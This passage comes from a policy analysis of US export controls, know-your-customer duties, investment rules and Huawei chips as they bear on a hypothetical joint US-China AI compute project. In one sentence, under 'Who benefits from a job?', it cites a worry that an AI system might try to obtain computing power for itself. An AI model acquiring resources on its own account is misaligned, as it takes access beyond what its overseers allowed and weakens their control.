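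Taken literally, the passage about providing models would cover much more than joint projects. A French company could train a model on 1,000 H100s and publish the weights, knowing that Chinese companies would be among the first to download them. BIS is very unlikely to have meant to require a licence for the data centre in that case, but nothing in the description excludes it. The passage appears in BIS's explanation of the rule, while the regulation itself refers only to access "to or for" covered companies. A court might therefore give the passage less weight, but a supplier deciding whether to ship would treat it as seriously as the regulation.

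Holland & Knight notes that the same rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, and that BIS thereby removed the control-list entry for advanced model weights. Sending the weights to Beijing no longer needs a licence under that entry, although using foreign data centres to produce them for a Chinese company may need one.

### Licences, and data centres in the United States

BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case, so a president who wanted a joint project could have BIS license one without going to Congress. The licence could include the terms the members had negotiated, such as a quota or a ban on downloading weights, and BIS could enforce them as licence conditions. BIS could do this for a cluster of any size. The main threat to this route is a permanent ban in the defence bill.

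The project could also avoid § 744.24 by putting the computers in the United States. National Law Review points out that the section restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and that chips in an American data centre have not been exported. The rule's notes and introduction also refer to foreign data centres. So if the 10,000 H100s were in Virginia, the Beijing institute could log in to 1,000 of them without anyone needing a licence under this section, whereas the same login to a cluster in Canada would require one.

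Under the wording of the rule, the easiest place to host Chinese users is the United States, even though it wants to keep them off the chips. This is awkward for the idea of third-country hosting. MacAskill's plan would put half the computers in the United States, so China could use that half with less legal difficulty than the other. If the two halves were linked, however, BIS might count the Chinese users' access in Virginia when deciding whether the chips in Canada needed a licence.

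The United States has other ways to stop an American operator from serving Chinese users, as the commerce secretary's letter to Anthropic showed. The gap also depends on BIS continuing to regulate chips by controlling their export. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act, which regulates remote use directly, could probably close the gap. China may also not want the computers outside its borders because of the intelligence risk Carnegie describes.

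### Does BIS have the power to do this?

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority for all of the rule. ECRA mainly covers the movement of items, but the November rule appears to regulate a service, often one that a foreign company provides to another. Regulating such a service goes against BIS's 2009 advice. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access.

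BIS's best reply is that it still controls items. The licence requirement applies to a chip, and the recipient's use of the chip only triggers it, much as BIS has long restricted ordinary goods when someone wants them for a missile. An operator that rents out computing power below the threshold, or on chips outside the EAR, needs no licence under § 744.24. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) similarly describes the rule as substantially narrowing the old position on computing services without, on its face, entirely overturning it.

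This argument is more convincing for new chips than for chips already delivered. When a supplier applies to export new chips, BIS can refuse or attach conditions, and it already attaches some about remote users. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, recipients of H200s in China must have procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. If a Malaysian company bought its chips in 2024 and now gives a Chinese customer a login, BIS can point to the new end use, but the company still owns and runs the chips and sells computing time, as it did before.

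A joint project would probably buy new chips, so the dispute would help it less than it would help existing operators. Suing would also be difficult because ECRA exempts BIS's actions from the usual judicial review of agency rules, though a company could still try to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers. Even an operator that won would need spare parts and newer chips within a few years, and BIS could refuse licences for those. If the defence bill passes with remote-access powers in it, the dispute will matter mostly for conduct before the bill took effect.

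### Did the 2023 rule already cover rentals?

BIS maintains that the 50% test is not new because § 744.23 has required a licence since 2023 whenever a covered company was a data centre's main remote user. On this view, some of the rentals in Southeast Asia broke the law from the start. BIS tells companies in that position that they "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure", which usually reduces the penalty for a violation.

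The wording of the 2023 rule offers a reasonable argument for this. The rule referred to chips "for" covered companies, which is broader than chips sold or shipped to them. In ordinary English, a data centre built so that a Chinese company can use most of it is "for" that company. If the rule had applied only to centres that Chinese companies owned, those companies could have avoided it by having a local partner hold the title.

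The opposing argument is mostly about what anyone could have known. The 2023 rule didn't mention rentals or a 50% line, and it left the old opinions on computing services in place. BIS was also still asking what rules IaaS providers might need, and SIIA (2024), a software trade association, complained in its January 2024 response about overlapping regulations. Legal 500's account of the 2009 and 2014 opinions concludes flatly that US export controls did not bar data centres from providing this access before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

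BIS's later statements are mixed on whether it already regulated these rentals. The May guidance (BIS, 2026) seemed to let existing operators carry on, but it applied only to those whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR. BIS can now say that renting most of a centre to a Chinese company was never consistent with them. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS calls § 744.24 a "new control" and a "logical extension" of existing ones. That fits BIS's position, because the new section adds cases in which Chinese companies use less than half of a centre, but it also fits the view that BIS had not regulated rentals at all.

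BIS's reading of the word "for" is possible, but an operator in 2024 probably could not have worked out that 49% was lawful and 51% was not. An enforcement case against someone who relied on the old opinions would be much weaker than one against a company that ignored the rule after 19 November.

No joint project was running in those years, so none has anything to disclose. The dispute could still limit a joint project's choice of operator, because BIS's reading puts at risk the companies with the most experience of serving Chinese users from third countries. A project that hired one of them would want to know whether a single Chinese customer had ever used more than half of any of that company's data centres.

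## What must the operator know about its users?

Under the November 2026 rule, whether a data centre's chips need a licence depends on who uses them, so the chip supplier and the operator must find out who the users are. Lawyers call this a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, a term from banks' duty to verify who their clients are.

A joint project would start with an advantage because its Chinese members would sign up under their own names. Most know-your-customer (KYC) duties are meant to catch customers who hide their identity. They work less well when the operator knows who a customer is but can't check what that customer plans to do.

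### A proposal borrowed from banking

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies verify their largest customers. At the time, American cloud companies had no such duty. The checks would apply to customers whose total computation exceeded a threshold, and providers can work out that total from their billing records. Providers would keep records, look for fraud, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. The government could also forbid sales above the threshold to organisations on the Entity List, the US export blacklist.

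Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, partly because a provider can measure a customer's use and end it at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after shipping it. They also expected a ban to cost American companies business while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere. Much the same argument supports giving a joint project's Chinese members remote access instead of chips, but only if the provider knows who is logging in.

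Egan and Heim's threshold would count a customer's computation over time, while BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP limits how much computing power a customer has at once. A Chinese company could use 757 H100s for years and stay just under BIS's limit, but it would eventually exceed a cumulative threshold. It could still avoid this by splitting its work among several providers, so Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information and the government to explain how they could do so without breaking antitrust law.

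In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) explains that American IaaS providers would have had to identify the beneficial owner of every account, meaning the person who really owns or controls it, and make their foreign resellers run the same checks. They would also have had to report any foreign customer whose transaction could produce a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* adds that the proposal included internal and outside audits and advance government approval of each provider's identification programme.

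The Commerce Department's proposed "know your customer" rule would probably have covered a joint project's cluster if an American company ran it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024), the definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) included computers that a provider dedicates to a single client. The rule would not have covered a Malaysian operator that wasn't reselling an American service.

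The department took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final one. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The part about reporting large training runs came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The part about identifying customers came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the current administration might find it easier to revive.

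### What chip sellers must ask now

In November 2026 BIS put much of the burden on the companies that sell chips and servers. Under Note 3 to § 744.24, the agency expects a seller to get the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to show them to BIS, so the seller must in effect know its customer's customers (National Law Review, 2026). The checks must also cover whether anyone in China or the other covered countries directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. BIS's stated reason is that companies could otherwise escape the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

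This question about ownership seems broader than the test for a licence, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singapore start-up with a Shanghai investor might not be a covered company, but the operator would still have to look into the investor's stake. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies that people in China own or control, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary bases it on headquarters. Under either reading, a treaty body that rented space from a commercial operator would probably have to declare its Chinese membership.

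If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows the chips are for a restricted use. The seller must then resolve the doubt before shipping or get a licence. One secretive institute need not hold up deliveries to the whole project, because the operator can count every user whose ownership is unclear as Chinese. If the total is still below the threshold, the missing information makes no difference.

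The seller's standard paperwork would be a bigger nuisance. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggests that sellers ask IaaS providers to attest that they don't give Chinese companies access to advanced chips for training AI models. A joint project's operator could not truthfully sign this if its Chinese members trained models. BIS also tells sellers to be wary of customers that first received advanced chips after October 2022, and to check data centres of 10 megawatts or more more carefully. A new treaty body ordering 10,000 H100s, whose servers would draw more than 10 megawatts, would raise all of these concerns. None of this is illegal, but a cautious seller would probably refuse to ship without a licence even if the Chinese share was small.

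Different duties would apply to any H200s that a split-hardware project put in China. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a list of remote users, which must include users based elsewhere if their ultimate parent is headquartered in China or one of the seven other listed places. The application must also describe the site's know-your-customer and physical security measures and commit the site to limiting how much computing it rents out, for inference as well as training.

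These conditions don't apply to a cluster in a third country, but they are the best available guide to what BIS might write into a joint project's licence. The November threshold and the January conditions don't cover the same countries. For example, an Iraqi company's use of a third-country cluster counts towards the threshold, but Iraq isn't among the eight places in the conditions. A project open to many countries would find it simplest to collect the same details from everyone.

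### Nvidia's reported limit on Chinese business

Nvidia may have its own rule on Chinese customers. On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had told cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* (2026), Nvidia's sales and regional teams gave the instruction without written notice, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* says the limit applies only to future contracts and that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes the limit as a share of revenue and quotes a complaint that it "will definitely hurt business".

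The reported limit apparently covers a cloud company's combined sales to all its Chinese customers, unlike BIS's 50% test, which is based on one company's share of a data centre's computing power.

A project that gave China a tenth of its cluster would easily meet this requirement, and might even help its operator meet it. Suppose a Malaysian company rents out 20,000 chips, 45% of them to Chinese customers. If it also hosted the project's 10,000 chips, with 1,000 for Chinese members, the Chinese share of its business would fall to a third, assuming that Nvidia counted the members' use as sales. The equal split that Goldstein and Salib propose would fail, because it gives non-Chinese users 50%, one point below the minimum.

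### What the checks are meant to catch

Megaspeed International illustrates the problem behind these duties. The Singapore-based company provides Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, some of them in Malaysia. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports that US agencies are investigating whether Megaspeed also diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China, but reports no charges or findings against the company.

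In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singapore law enforcement checked the company's sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may have been sent on from there. Malaysia is investigating whether chips brought into the country have been re-exported.

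Megaspeed openly rented computing power to Chinese companies, and whether any of those rentals broke the law before November 2026 depends on the dispute over the 2023 rule. The alleged diversion of chips to Chinese companies is a separate matter. Customer records are useful for identifying rentals, because an operator that thinks its business is lawful has little reason to falsify them. They do little to detect smuggling, because an operator that planned to send its servers elsewhere could falsify them.

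Physical checks are more useful against smuggling. BIS's 2025 guidance recommends that sellers visit the data centre or send independent auditors, and ask whether it has enough power, cooling and floor space for the servers ordered. If a customer ordered 10,000 H100s for a building with a 2-megawatt supply, most of them would clearly be going somewhere else. A joint project should pass such checks easily, because it would have a known address and staff from several governments, some of whom would notice if servers were missing.

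### Who benefits from a job?

In a joint project the operator could verify identity with passports, business registrations and personal logins. AI agents complicate this slightly, since a researcher may have agents that write and submit jobs under the researcher's account. Egan and Heim worried in 2023 that an AI system might try to get computing power for itself, and wanted providers to verify that every customer was a real legal entity. A project could require each agent to have its own login, registered to a person responsible for its actions.

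Establishing who a job is for is harder. Legal 500 advises operators to ask who signed the contract, who ultimately benefits from the computing, and whether an intermediary is training models for a restricted company. If the Beijing institute trains a model for Alibaba, the count hardly changes, because the institute's chips probably count as Chinese anyway.

The harder cases involve members that aren't Chinese. Suppose a pilot project stays under the threshold by giving Chinese users no more than 750 H100s. A German university then uses one eight-chip server to fine-tune a model for a Chinese carmaker. The total is now 758 chips, or 12,000,656 TPP, which exceeds the threshold, so the operator needs a licence. The project would therefore have to ask all its members, not just the Chinese ones, who their computing jobs are for.

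### Would the results reach the military?

American officials would probably care most about military use. China's government encourages civilian laboratories to share technology with the armed forces, under a policy known as military-civil fusion, so the operator can't rule out military use just because a user belongs to a civilian institute.

One approach is to admit only institutions without military ties. BIS had such a test in a programme it expanded to data centres in 2024, which let approved operators receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each order. According to BIS, an operator, its parents, its subsidiaries and their staff in their professional capacities all had to be free of ties to military and military-intelligence users. Operators might also have to give detailed information about their customers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated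 End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024). The November 2026 rule abolished this route for data centres, so a joint project could only borrow its criteria.

Those criteria would fit a joint project badly. If a member government counted as a parent, nearly every intergovernmental body would fail them, because nearly every government has an army. The project could instead apply the test to the institutions that send users. But China would presumably want the same test for everyone, and several leading American AI companies have worked for the US Defense Department. Negotiators might find it easier to restrict what users do on the cluster than to exclude everyone with a military contract.

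That approach requires the project to judge each job by its stated purpose. Suppose the institute wants to train a model that estimates harvests from satellite images. A reviewer would probably approve the job, and the institute could be sincere. But if the institute downloads the weights, someone in China could adapt the model to find aircraft shelters, using far less computing than the original training took. The operator's records would contain no sign of a problem, even if they were accurate and complete.

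### Records for each job

The project would need at least five kinds of record. The table shows what they would contain for the researcher's earlier job, which used 500 accelerators for three days, assuming that job trained the harvest model.

| Record | Entry for this job | How well the operator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Named user | The researcher, and any AI agents working for the researcher | Well, with identity documents and personal logins |
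| Home institution | The institute, its parent body, its funders and any outside client | Partly, from business registers and contracts |
| Purpose | Estimating harvests from satellite images | Poorly, unless reviewers can read the code and data |
| Chip-hours | 500 chips × 72 hours = 36,000 | Fully, from its own billing records |
| Outputs taken | Each file's name, size, type and recipient | Fully when the file leaves, and not at all afterwards |

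Reviewing the larger jobs would not take many people. A tenth of 10,000 H100s provides 8.76 million chip-hours a year, enough for 243 jobs of this size, or fewer than five a week. Nobody could review small jobs this way, because the institute could submit more than a million a year if it ran only one-hour jobs on eight chips. The project would need a size threshold above which a person reads the job description, and a rule for adding up related jobs so that users can't avoid review by splitting a large run into small ones.

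The record of what users download deserves the most care, because the operator can't undo a download. For ordinary results, recording the file's size and type may be enough. For model weights, the project could require a named recipient and a written promise not to pass them on, which would at least give the other members grounds for a complaint if the model turned up elsewhere.

### Who could inspect the records?

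Under the November rule, the seller must be able to give BIS the operator's customer checks. China is unlikely to like this, because information about Chinese users would go first to an American chip company, or to a server maker under the same duty, and from there possibly to the US government. Hosting the cluster in a neutral country wouldn't prevent this. A licence would probably let BIS ask for more.

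The host government would also want to see some of the records. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. China would have less reason to object to these figures because they describe the data centre, not its users. US inspectors also depend on the host government. For example, Commerce agents worked with Singapore's law enforcement when they checked Megaspeed's sites.

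More members might accept an independent auditor. BIS's 2025 guidance recommends having outside auditors check a data centre's statements, and the abandoned 2024 proposal also included them. The auditor could read the complete records and tell members only whether each institution had kept to its quota and declared purpose. If the auditor found a violation, the agreement could entitle the other members to the details. BIS might not accept this, because under Note 3 the seller should hold enough information to show that it didn't know of a restricted use, and an auditor's certificate with the names removed might not be enough to avoid a penalty.

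Inspection also depends on whether the inspecting government is willing to act. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A president would have even more reason to overlook a violation during a joint project, because acting on it could end the project.

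### What might Chinese institutions refuse to disclose?

The operator may first have difficulty getting individual names. BIS's 2025 guidance warned that foreign parties who train models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for Chinese companies may go on the Entity List, even if they broke no rule. An institute that describes its work truthfully could give the US government evidence for listing it later. Its researchers may also worry about their visas. The institute would have good reason to describe its projects vaguely, which would make the records nearly useless for judging the purpose of the work.

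Chinese law may also prevent Chinese institutes from answering the operator's questions. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without government approval, and BIS may count as one because it enforces export law. The Chinese government could approve a fixed set of disclosures when it signs the agreement. Otherwise, each institute would have to decide for itself whether answering the operator might break Chinese law.

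Institutes would probably object more to sharing training data and code than to sharing names, because a reviewer from OpenAI or Nvidia would learn a lot about their valuable training methods. American members would object just as strongly to a reviewer from Alibaba. The two sides might therefore agree to let only the auditor's staff read code, and only inside the data centre, without taking anything out.

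Some institutions will still refuse, and the project could offer them less access in return for less disclosure. An institute that won't explain its jobs could send questions to a finished model, since the operator sees every exchange anyway. One that accepts review of its code could train models on the cluster, and one that also reports what happens to its results could download model weights. If only a few Chinese institutions chose the last option, the United States might consider the system a success, while China could reasonably complain that it was paying for computing power its best laboratories couldn't use.

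## What happens when China contributes money, staff or its own chips?

China could contribute cash, researchers or Chinese-made chips to a joint project. Cash is the easiest for the other members to accept, but it gains China little without a US licence.

### What would a Chinese share cost?

Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its data centre chips, so this estimate assumes an H100 costs $30,000, including its share of the server and network. The 10,000 chips in the example cluster would then cost $300 million, and their servers would draw about 13 megawatts. The Global Times editorial on building data centres in China put American construction costs at $8 million to $12 million a megawatt, so construction would add $104 million to $156 million. China's tenth of the total would be roughly $40 million to $46 million.

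Any large government could pay $43 million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei forecasts $12 billion in revenue from its AI processors this year, or $43 million about every day and a third. Money would matter more in a project with a million chips, where a tenth of them would cost over $4 billion at the same prices.

Without a licence, most of that money would get China no extra computing power. Chinese companies can use at most 757 H100s before § 744.24 applies. On the same assumptions, those chips and their share of the building cost $31 million to $35 million. A Chinese member that paid $4 billion towards the larger cluster could still use only 757 chips unless BIS licensed more.

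What the project spends China's money on also matters. The older provision on chips "for" Chinese entities, § 744.23(a)(3), applies when such an entity is the purchaser "directly or indirectly", according to BIS's explanation as quoted by Holland & Knight. If China's contribution went towards Nvidia's invoice, BIS could call the Chinese member an indirect purchaser, even if a Malaysian operator ordered and received the chips. The project could instead spend Chinese money only on construction, electricity and salaries. Construction alone would cost more than twice China's share, so the project could spend all of China's money this way. The separation is partly bookkeeping, because Chinese money spent on the building frees other members' money for chips, but it would give the supplier a better answer if BIS asked who had paid for them.

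### When does Chinese ownership bring in US rules?

If a Chinese group became the ultimate parent of the company running the data centre, that company would be covered and would need a licence for its chips, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) confirms. Minority stakes are safer. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the November rule, advises that Chinese founders, employees or minority shareholders don't by themselves make a company covered. But Holland & Knight thinks BIS's instructions on customer checks take control into account as well as ownership, so it is unclear whether an operator would be covered if a Chinese state fund held 30% of it and chose its chief executive.

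Another test may soon apply to investors on US blacklists. Under BIS's Affiliates Rule, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its blacklisted owners if together they hold 50% or more of it, so stakes of 30% and 20% would be enough. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) reports that BIS has suspended this rule until 10 January 2027, when the US-China trade truce also expires. Huawei and several Chinese universities that might want to join a project are on the Entity List.

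American partners face restrictions of their own. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has regulated American investment in certain Chinese technology ventures. The rules would apply if, for example, OpenAI and a Chinese state fund both took shares in the project. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Final Regulations To Implement Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024) explains that the Chinese government counts as a restricted party, as does any entity at least half owned by Chinese persons. In a joint venture, the Chinese partner counts as a restricted party by taking part, according to the regulation as reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US customs and trade rules. Keeping the Chinese stake small therefore doesn't avoid the rules.

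U.S. investment rules could bar the American partner from going ahead, depending on what the venture does. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that the current rules prohibit AI investments that involve military, intelligence or mass-surveillance uses or very high training compute. They require notice of some less sensitive investments and don't restrict the rest. A frontier project would almost certainly use enough compute to be prohibited. But U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* lets the Treasury secretary exempt individual transactions, so a president who wanted the project could still have it exempted.

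In October 2026 Treasury proposed much stricter rules that would bar Americans from investing in any covered Chinese-linked company that develops AI, whatever the size or purpose of its models. The ban would include joint ventures that form no new company, and companies that Chinese persons control only by contract. Even a small venture to train crop-forecasting models might need an exemption. Comments are due by 7 December, and the law calls for final regulations by 13 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). The regulations would not apply retroactively.

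### Fee or equity?

A membership fee would avoid most of these problems. Treasury indicated, when discussing biotechnology, that its programme generally does not cover licensing, consulting or procurement contracts, but that collaborations involving equity or a joint venture need case-by-case analysis. The same reasoning should apply to a contract for computing time. The proposal is stricter about contracts that transfer technology or technical knowledge, so a fee that also paid for lessons in training frontier models would be riskier.

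Host governments also screen investments. The EU's 2019 screening regulation named AI, semiconductors and data storage among the sensitive areas, and let governments consider whether a foreign state controls the investor. Britain requires advance notice from anyone who acquires more than a quarter of a company in certain sectors, including AI. Paying for computing time doesn't normally lead to such a review, because the customer acquires no part of the company.

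| | Membership fee | Equity stake |
|---|---|---|
| What China gets | Computing time or results while it pays | A share of profits, usually with votes |
| US export rules | Depend on who uses or buys the chips | May also cover the operator itself |
| US outbound-investment rules | Probably don't apply to a simple fee | Prohibit a frontier joint venture unless Treasury exempts it |
| Host-country screening | Unlikely | Likely, and closer for state investors |

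China wouldn't need shares to have a say, since a treaty can give votes to members that pay a fee. Without shares, it would mainly lose a claim on profits. That loss might be large in a plan like MacAskill's, because a project that built AGI could be worth far more than its members had paid in. But China would have trouble collecting those profits anyway if an American partner couldn't lawfully own shares alongside it.

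### Who employs the researchers?

The November rule depends on where the employer is headquartered, and AnJie Broad confirms that staff nationality isn't part of the test. The obstacles a Chinese researcher faces therefore depend on who employs them as well as where they work.

| Researcher's situation | Counts towards the threshold? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Employed by the Beijing institute, logs in from Beijing | Yes, if the institute is covered | The limit on chips |
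| Employed by the institute, sent to the data centre for a year | Probably | The limit on chips, visas and Chinese permission to travel |
| Chinese citizen employed by the project, works at the data centre | Apparently not | Visas, Chinese permission to travel, and US licences for sharing controlled know-how with foreign staff |
| Chinese citizen employed by the project, logs in from Beijing | Apparently not | US licences for controlled software or know-how sent to Beijing |

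If a researcher left the institute to join the project, BIS would have good reason to check whether the change of employer was real. The move would look like a sham if the institute still chose the experiments, topped up the salary and got the weights. To make it more convincing, the project could pay the whole salary, set the work itself and give every member the results on the same terms.

A sham resignation could lead to a large fine. AnJie Broad notes that a customer doesn't break US export rules just by buying or using computing power, but may break them by giving false information about itself or helping others evade a licence. The maximum civil fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, so a $43 million contract could lead to a fine of $86 million.

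China's own restrictions may be a bigger obstacle. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials were discouraging leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers from visiting the United States and its allies. The report is nearly two years old and describes pressure rather than a legal ban, so it is weak evidence of how China would treat an official project. If the pressure continued, China would probably find it easier to send people to Malaysia than to Virginia or the Netherlands. It could also exempt the project's staff from its restrictions.

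If China contributes staff, it could slow the project by recalling people who know how the project's training code works. The damage would take longer to appear than if the operator cut off Chinese logins, which it can do in seconds, but replacing those people might take months.

Staff would be the most valuable contribution for both sides if the project needs ideas more than money. The November rule barely addresses what Chinese staff would learn, because BIS wrote it to control computing power. A US government worried mainly about training methods might therefore prefer that the project give someone in Beijing remote access with a small computing quota rather than hire a Chinese engineer.

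### How good are Huawei's chips, and how many are there?

Huawei's Ascend line is the obvious source of Chinese chips. By TPP, one Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100. Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by connecting large numbers of them into "super-nodes" that work almost like one machine. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 super-nodes with the 910C are in use. If each has 384 chips, as Huawei's standard version does, that is 384,000 chips, or about 290,000 H100-equivalents. Abecassis and colleagues' chart showed only 231,000 H100-equivalents across all AI chips in China a year earlier, so Chinese supply either has grown quickly or was already larger than the chart suggested.

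China's largest technology companies now mainly order a newer chip, the Ascend 950PR. According to Tom's Hardware, it is better at inference than at training, and Huawei planned to make about 750,000 in 2026. A training version, the 950DT, was due in the last quarter of that year. City News Service reports that the next generation, the 960, should follow in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, with twice the performance. In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) cautions that some of Huawei's numbers still need to be backed by a datasheet.

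Peddie notes that Huawei admits the supply of these chips can't keep up with demand, and Tom's Hardware reports that the price of the 950PR has risen by about 20%. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the chips, also gets substantially fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than its Taiwanese competitor TSMC. China could spare 10,000 chips for a joint project, which is just over 1% of Huawei's target for the year, but Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would have to wait longer for theirs.

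The members would also have to agree on what the chips are worth. Dividing Huawei's expected revenue of $12 billion by 750,000 chips gives $16,000 each. This is a rough estimate because the revenue includes older chips and Huawei may miss its target. At that price, China could cover a $43 million share with about 2,700 chips. But the other members might not want to give full credit for chips that their researchers can't safely use.

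### Does using an Ascend chip break US rules?

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (May 2025) warned that anyone using certain Chinese AI chips in any country without BIS's authorisation risks breaking US export rules. The guidance lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, use, finance or service an item under the EAR if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. BIS argues that the EAR probably covers advanced Chinese chips because their makers used American software, or equipment based on American technology. If so, the designer would have needed a licence to send its design to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. BIS thinks these licences were very likely required, in which case any chips made without them were produced in violation of the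 rules.

Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concludes that the guidance amounts to a prohibition for both Americans and foreigners, and that no licence exception applies. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* warns that the guidance could also affect lenders, logistics companies and academic institutions.

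BIS doesn't appear to have withdrawn the guidance. The 950PR isn't on the list, but BIS calls the list illustrative and suspects every Chinese-designed chip above its control threshold, which the 950PR very likely exceeds. This will soon matter outside China, if it doesn't already. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that Huawei planned to sell computing time on 950 clusters to global customers from 30 November.

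The warning hasn't stopped Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent from ordering Ascends. Chinese companies that can't get the best American chips anyway have little to lose. A Malaysian operator with 10,000 H100s has much more to lose, because the possible penalties include losing access to American exports. Complying could also get it into trouble with China, which answered the guidance by invoking its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law against those who help carry out such measures.

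The safest place for the project's Ascends would therefore be in China, under a Chinese owner. If they were installed beside the H100s in Malaysia, the operator's technicians would service them and the project's bank might finance them. American researchers who sent jobs to Ascends in China would still be using them. BIS could authorise these activities, but it would then be approving the use of chips that it presumes involved a violation of its rules. Its exception for technical analysis covers only tests of what an individual chip can do.

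### Why not train one model on both kinds of chip?

Even with BIS's approval, the members would have trouble using Ascends and H100s in one training run. In ordinary training, the chips average their results before each new step, so the fastest have to wait for the slowest.

Suppose the project trained on 10,000 H100s and 10,000 Ascend 910Cs and gave every chip the same amount of work. Judging by TPP, the H100s would be idle for about a quarter of the time, and the 20,000 chips would do the work of 15,200 H100s, although their combined TPP equals that of 17,600. Engineers could recover some of the loss by giving the Ascends less work, but they would have to find the right division by trial and error, because TPP doesn't predict exactly how fast a chip does each kind of calculation.

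Connecting the two groups is harder. Nvidia's fastest chip-to-chip links, NVLink, don't work with Huawei's equivalent, UnifiedBus, so the groups would have to exchange data over a slower ordinary network. For a model with a trillion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, one full exchange is 2 terabytes, which takes 40 seconds over a single 400-gigabit link. Engineers can install hundreds of such links inside one building, but doing so between Malaysia and Inner Mongolia would be extremely expensive. The groups could exchange results less often, but this also adds time, as in the small experiment Belfield cites.

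The software differs as well. Programs for Nvidia's chips rely on a set of tools called CUDA, while Huawei's Ascend chips use CANN. Tom's Hardware notes that Huawei's engineers reportedly worked directly with the Chinese developer DeepSeek to prepare its V4 model for Ascend chips. A project that trained on both kinds of chip would have to write and tune the most demanding parts of its program twice, then make sure that both versions gave the same results.

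Chinese and Nvidia chips might not work well together, because they also handle numbers differently. Developers save time by storing numbers in short formats such as FP8, which uses 8 bits. Tom's Hardware describes Huawei's 950PR as the only Chinese processor that supports FP8, so Huawei's 910C would have to do the same work with longer numbers. Nvidia's H100 takes about twice as long to work in 16 bits as in 8. Even chips that use the same format may round results differently, which makes errors harder to trace. These differences would also weaken the check that Rinberg and colleagues designed against the theft of model weights, because a trusted server has to reproduce the model's answers almost exactly.

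No public account appears to describe a frontier model trained in one run across Nvidia and Ascend chips. AnJie Broad notes that quite a few Chinese chips already do pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of making a model, so the obstacle is more in mixing the hardware than in training on Chinese chips.

### What could Chinese chips do separately?

A finished model is much easier to move between Nvidia and Ascend chips than a half-finished training run. DeepSeek released V4's weights in standard formats that software for Nvidia chips can also read. The project could therefore train on H100s and use the Ascends for separate jobs.

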